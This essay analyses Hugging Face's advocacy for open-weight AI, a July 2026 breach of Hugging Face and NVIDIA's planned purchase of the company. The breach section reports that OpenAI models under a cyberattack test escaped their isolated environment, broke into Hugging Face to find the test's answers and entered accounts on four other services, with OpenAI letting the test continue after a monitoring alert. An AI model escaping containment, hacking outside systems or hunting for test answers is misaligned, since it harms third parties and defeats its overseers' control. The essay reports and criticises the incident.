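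Hugging Face considered nonconsensual sexual images the most serious and pressing risk of new models. It noted that the most worrying models were far too small to reach the proposed compute limits, and that a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. These points supported its case against thresholds but were a weaker defense of its own moderation, since AI Forensics later found image-editing apps on its platform.

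The NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024. It gave two main reasons for treating open weights more strictly. Open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall than closed models, though closed models also have weak points, and developers give up control of the open-weight models they release. The NTIA noted that people could pass on their copies of a model even after a platform such as Hugging Face removed it. The French company Mistral had released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that needs no central website.

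Hugging Face answered that platforms can add warnings, restrict downloads and remove models, so fewer people find them. It also requires documentation for models with more than 10,000 downloads, which excludes at least half of the models on the platform. It argued that open weights improve safety because outside researchers can test models cheaply and repeat each other's experiments, whereas a company can change the model behind an API without telling anyone. Hugging Face based part of this case on the history of open-source software. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, saw important differences between open-source software and open-weight models. For instance, a programmer can find an error by reading source code but not by reading billions of weights.

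The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, and that it collect evidence so it could act if the risks grew. This was close to what Hugging Face wanted, but other organizations had given similar advice. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, had asked for no restrictions at all, and Stanford had also argued from marginal risk, so the agency would probably have received the same advice without Hugging Face's submission.

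### The AI Action Plan and the company's interests

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked what to include in a national AI Action Plan, and Solaiman responded with two Hugging Face colleagues, Avijit Ghosh and Yacine Jernite. They recommended public computing for open-source projects, more open datasets, energy-efficiency ratings for AI, and full funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. On security, they wanted the government to extend established cybersecurity practices to AI and recommended open-weight models for sensitive settings because an agency can run them on computers with no internet connection.

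The new response presented open weights as a source of American leadership, whereas the NTIA response a year before had discussed at length when they might be dangerous. The two agencies had asked different questions, which explains part of the change in tone, but the new response was also less careful with evidence. It stated that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value. These figures come from research that compared the cost of writing open-source software once with the cost if every company that used it had to replace it. They do not predict what another $4 billion would earn, especially if spent on AI models. The response also praised a small Hugging Face model for beating Anthropic's Claude, on mathematics in one place and on coding in another.

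The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The plan called for a supportive environment for open models, let developers decide whether to release weights, and backed the research resource. These were major points in Hugging Face's response, but the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, including one from the Open Source Initiative urging the government to adopt its definition of open-source AI.

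Hugging Face would gain from most of its proposals. Duties on uploaders could shrink its catalog of models, and public money for open projects could enlarge it. In 2024 it also suggested extra scrutiny for models that run on large amounts of cloud computing, which would have affected closed competitors heavily. During the drafting of the EU code, Hugging Face pointed out that the large developers had interests too. The company sometimes accepted burdens on open developers, such as the baseline duties in 2023 and the cyberattack assessments in 2025. Its calls for more public disclosure are less of a concession, since open developers already tend to disclose more.

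### Agent security and Chinese models

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running code or using websites with little supervision. Hugging Face responded in February. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments and found that the most common position was to extend existing security frameworks. Hugging Face had recommended this approach for AI in general the year before.

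In NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents create new threats and that established cybersecurity practices need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to publish practical guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. Because so many commenters agreed, Hugging Face's contribution would be hard to isolate even if NIST adopted every suggestion.

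That summer the argument over open weights turned to China. Senior US officials discussed sanctions on Chinese developers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They had some reason for concern, because two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology but still defended open weights in general. Its August framework for voluntary cooperation with AI developers left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

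The Decoder attributed the retreat from a ban to an outcry from Silicon Valley, which makes it the clearest case of industry influence on US policy toward open models. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter in support of open weights, and American companies that relied on cheap Chinese models also had reasons to object. Hugging Face opposed a ban, but so did much larger companies.

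## Clem Delangue on AI risk and the July 2026 attack

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for open AI before the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023. Hendrix (2023) published a record of the hearing in *Transcript*. Delangue said that open research had kept the United States ahead in AI and that hundreds of thousands of small companies could build on it. He also thought openness made AI safer, because universities, nonprofits and legislators could examine open systems and counterbalance the power of large companies. The "ethical openness" he described included model cards, moderation and staged releases, which Solaiman had studied at OpenAI, and did not require developers to publish everything at once.

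The committee's chairman asked how Congress could avoid rules that stifle innovation. Delangue compared AI to software and said Congress should regulate specific uses in risky sectors, not the technology in general. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, disagreed about the largest models. He said nobody may know enough in advance to list their dangerous uses, and he wanted developers to test models before training or deploying them. The attack three years later supports Matheny's view on this point, since it came from an internal test, which rules about final uses would not have covered.

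By June 2026 the US government was scrutinizing Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a possible national security threat. In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), Delangue suggested that being called "too dangerous" might be good marketing for an AI company, though such a warning can also be correct. Researchers had made a similar point about marketing when discussing GPT-2 in 2019, but Hugging Face itself withheld a large model that year. Seventeen days after the interview, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had broken into its network.

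### The attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described an autonomous attacker that had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing how well they could break into computer systems, so it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that normally block such work. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. No employee had told them to do this, and as Perrigo reported, OpenAI did not notice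 for several days. The models also got into accounts on four other services.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff traced the activity but decided the test could continue. OpenAI disclosed this on August 26 in a detailed technical account. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to publish its side of the story.

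On August 2 the CBS program *Face the Nation* asked Delangue whether the developers had lost control. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he blamed engineers' mistakes and compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people run without checking each step and which causes trouble if it leaks. The comparison is fair about responsibility, because OpenAI's engineers designed the test and chose to run it without the usual safeguards. But unlike a faulty dishwasher, OpenAI's models looked for another way to finish the job. They used a lot of computing power to find a way out, then inferred where the answers might be. In 2025 Hugging Face had told the drafters of the EU code that loss of control over AI resembled science fiction. The July attack did limited damage, but it makes that view hard to defend.

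Delangue wanted companies to disclose attacks by their agents and to remain legally accountable for them. He also said outsiders should be able to see the agents' traces, meaning the engineers' instructions and the steps the agents took. The traces would help people work out whether a human, the surrounding system or the AI had gone wrong. When the host asked about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, he did not endorse it and argued for wider access and more transparency.

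Delangue's request for disclosure is probably the best-supported part of his response. OpenAI's own account made the June 27 alert public two months later, showing that an escape that had seemed unforeseen had followed a warning. Traces from that day could also show what the on-call staff knew when they let the test continue.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM 5.2

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

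The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. With the model's help, its staff reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data and the credentials stayed inside the company.

On his weblog, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The incident is also a good example of the difference Solaiman and her co-authors described between availability and access. The commercial models were available to Hugging Face but lacked utility for this task because they refused to do it.

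GLM 5.2 also has access problems. It has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). By Solaiman and her co-authors' method, running it would take 12 H100 chips, which would cost about $300,000 to buy at early 2025 prices and less to rent. A hospital or a small business would also need someone who knew how to run it, while Hugging Face already had the computers and the experts.

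When the CBS host raised concerns about relying on Chinese AI, Delangue said the company had used an American version of the model, improved by NVIDIA. In its disclosure, however, the company named Z.ai's own version. Either way, the model ran on Hugging Face's computers, so Z.ai would not have received the log.

### Does the attack support open weights?

Delangue argued that keeping models private had failed, because an unreleased model had taken part in the attack. He also argued that more open models would make the world safer, because Hugging Face had defended itself with one.

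Delangue is right that secrecy did not make OpenAI's prototype safe. But the models escaped because the test environment had flaws and OpenAI let the test continue after an alert, and publishing the weights would have fixed neither problem. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted its researchers' access to it. Nobody could have taken those steps for every copy if the weights had been on Hugging Face.

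The open model's role in the defense was also smaller than Delangue implied. Perrigo reported that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese model. In its disclosure, the company instead credited its monitoring system, without naming the model inside it, and said that GLM 5.2 analyzed the log. That analysis was still useful, because a company needs to know which credentials were stolen before it can replace them, but it helped investigate the attack rather than stop it.

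Defenders could also avoid the refusals through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets security teams apply to use its models for this kind of work. Hugging Face joined only after the attack. If it had joined earlier, a closed model might have analyzed the log. But a company may not think to apply until it is already under attack, and it must send sensitive data to an outside provider. In this case the provider could have been OpenAI, whose models were carrying out the attack. Hugging Face takes account of this better in its written advice than Delangue does in his interviews. The company recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own computers, and states that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

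The refusals also weaken Hugging Face's 2024 argument about marginal risk. When closed models refuse to process real attack code, an open model that processes it gives both attackers and defenders a capability that those closed models don't.

Delangue argues that attackers and defenders should have the same tools. In CNBC's September 2026 transcript, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, he said that "the real risk" was a massive asymmetry of power and capabilities between two players. He argued that if attacks become more sophisticated, defense will too. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, went further and said that open tools favor defenders because defenders far outnumber attackers.

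Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a structural advantage. This is the main disagreement, and giving attackers and defenders the same models does not settle it. In software, one person can find a flaw and publish a fix for everyone, but an attacker needs only one system whose owner has not installed it. In biology, defenders might still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. The July attack is weak evidence about who has the advantage in either field, because the attackers had a more capable prototype, the target was a company full of AI specialists, and the models were looking for test answers rather than trying to cause as much damage as possible.

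Perrigo wrote in late July that open models were widely considered to be three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. By that estimate, models of similar ability would become free for anyone to download, including defenders, between late October 2026 and late January 2027. Until then, anyone relying on open models would be defending themselves with weaker tools.

Delangue's focus on access leaves out some other risks. In the September interview, CNBC's host asked about security experts who feared that the reasoning of OpenAI's new Astra model would be harder to monitor. Delangue replied that keeping models closed did not work and that everyone should be able to defend themselves. Public weights would let more researchers study such a model, but they would not by themselves make its reasoning readable, and a company that ran it could still lose control of it.

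### The open letter and the alliance

The attack became public while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its role, Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Three days later, technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership," an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Microsoft also posted the letter, and NVIDIA counted more than 200 companies and organizations among its signers.

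Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed. OpenAI and Google added their names after publication, so support extended beyond companies that depend on open models. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei said he had never called for a ban and would not support one. He proposed that the government test all models above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. He wanted those tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk.

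Amodei's proposal would at least produce evidence, and for open weights that evidence would come while the developer could still decide not to publish. But Delangue had pointed out that the July attack happened during development. A test before release can come too late if a model is already dangerous inside the company building it.

On July 27, NVIDIA and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source tools for defending against cyberattacks. In its announcement, NVIDIA cited Hugging Face's experience as an example and argued that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own computers.

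Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, thought this was not enough. Dozens of organizations and several academics signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated July 31, which asked Congress to investigate the attack and consider binding rules for developing and testing the most advanced models. They welcomed the alliance as a sign that companies recognized the danger. But a voluntary group cannot force anyone to join, set the same safety standards for every company, guarantee independent evaluation or hold members to account when something fails.

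The alliance could produce good security software. Better tools might have helped Hugging Face detect the intruders sooner, but they would not have required OpenAI to stop its test on June 27. Delangue partly agreed with Public Citizen, since mandatory disclosure and legal accountability also need a law. He mainly disagreed with proposals that would let the government restrict the models themselves.

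The dispute over Chinese models also complicated Delangue's 2023 argument that openness serves American interests. Stan reported in *American models broke into Hugging Face* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, more than any other country's. Delangue said that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating" open models, and attributed this to American companies working in silos while Chinese ones built on each other's research. Stan noted that this explanation was convenient for a company whose business is hosting open models, but found it hard to dismiss after the attack. Delangue told CBS that American companies can benefit from Chinese models by downloading and adapting them. That is a weaker claim than the one he made to Congress, that openness would help the United States keep its lead.

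### The sale to NVIDIA

On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. NVIDIA had already invested in Hugging Face in a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $4.5 billion. Outlook Business, citing the Financial Times, reported that Hugging Face had turned down a further $500 million from NVIDIA in 2025, at a valuation of $7 billion. It also cited a report that Hugging Face's annual revenue was $150 million, which would make the purchase price about 86 times revenue.

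Delangue told CNBC that he had approached Huang over the summer because open-source AI needed more resources, scale and visibility. He described a choice between a future in which everyone rents AI from a few companies and one in which people can own and build it themselves. The attack had reinforced his view that open models were important. He said all three founders would stay and that he wanted Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million. Huang said there had been other bidders.

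According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), NVIDIA committed in a filing with the US financial regulator to keep Hugging Face an open platform, to let people keep choosing which models and datasets they upload and download, and to continue supporting other companies' chips. Huang also promised publicly that nobody would need NVIDIA's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, but the filing did not include that promise. He resigned from NVIDIA on November 11, so the promise now depends on other executives. The company gave no reason for his resignation in its filing.

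The deal has not closed. NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and the host of *Face the Nation* still described Hugging Face as "in the process of being acquired" when Delangue returned to the show on December 6, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). In early December, with a spy scandal hanging over the deal, Delangue said he still trusted NVIDIA and Huang, according to International Business Times' *Hugging Face CEO Says Super Excited to Join Nvidia, Defends Jensen Huang* (2026).

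The sale is in tension with Delangue's warnings about concentrated power. Huang called NVIDIA the largest AI computing platform in the world, and the company would also own the largest platform for sharing models. NVIDIA publishes its own models there too, more than 500 by DW's count. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) pointed out that NVIDIA would learn which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. Competitors would not necessarily have this information.

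NVIDIA has a good reason to keep models open. Huang said cloud providers account for only half of its business, and open models largely drive the other half. When more people run their own models, more people buy chips. But NVIDIA has much less reason to help those people use a competitor's chips, so the promise about other chipmakers will probably be the harder one to keep. The company could favor its own products without banning anything, for instance by making them the default or easiest to set up. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that staying neutral would help Hugging Face retain its developers, which gives NVIDIA some commercial reason for restraint.

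Open weights offer some protection against a bad owner. NVIDIA could not recall models that people have already downloaded, and users could publish those with suitable licenses on another site. They would find it much harder to bring over the other users, who make Hugging Face a useful place to look for a model.
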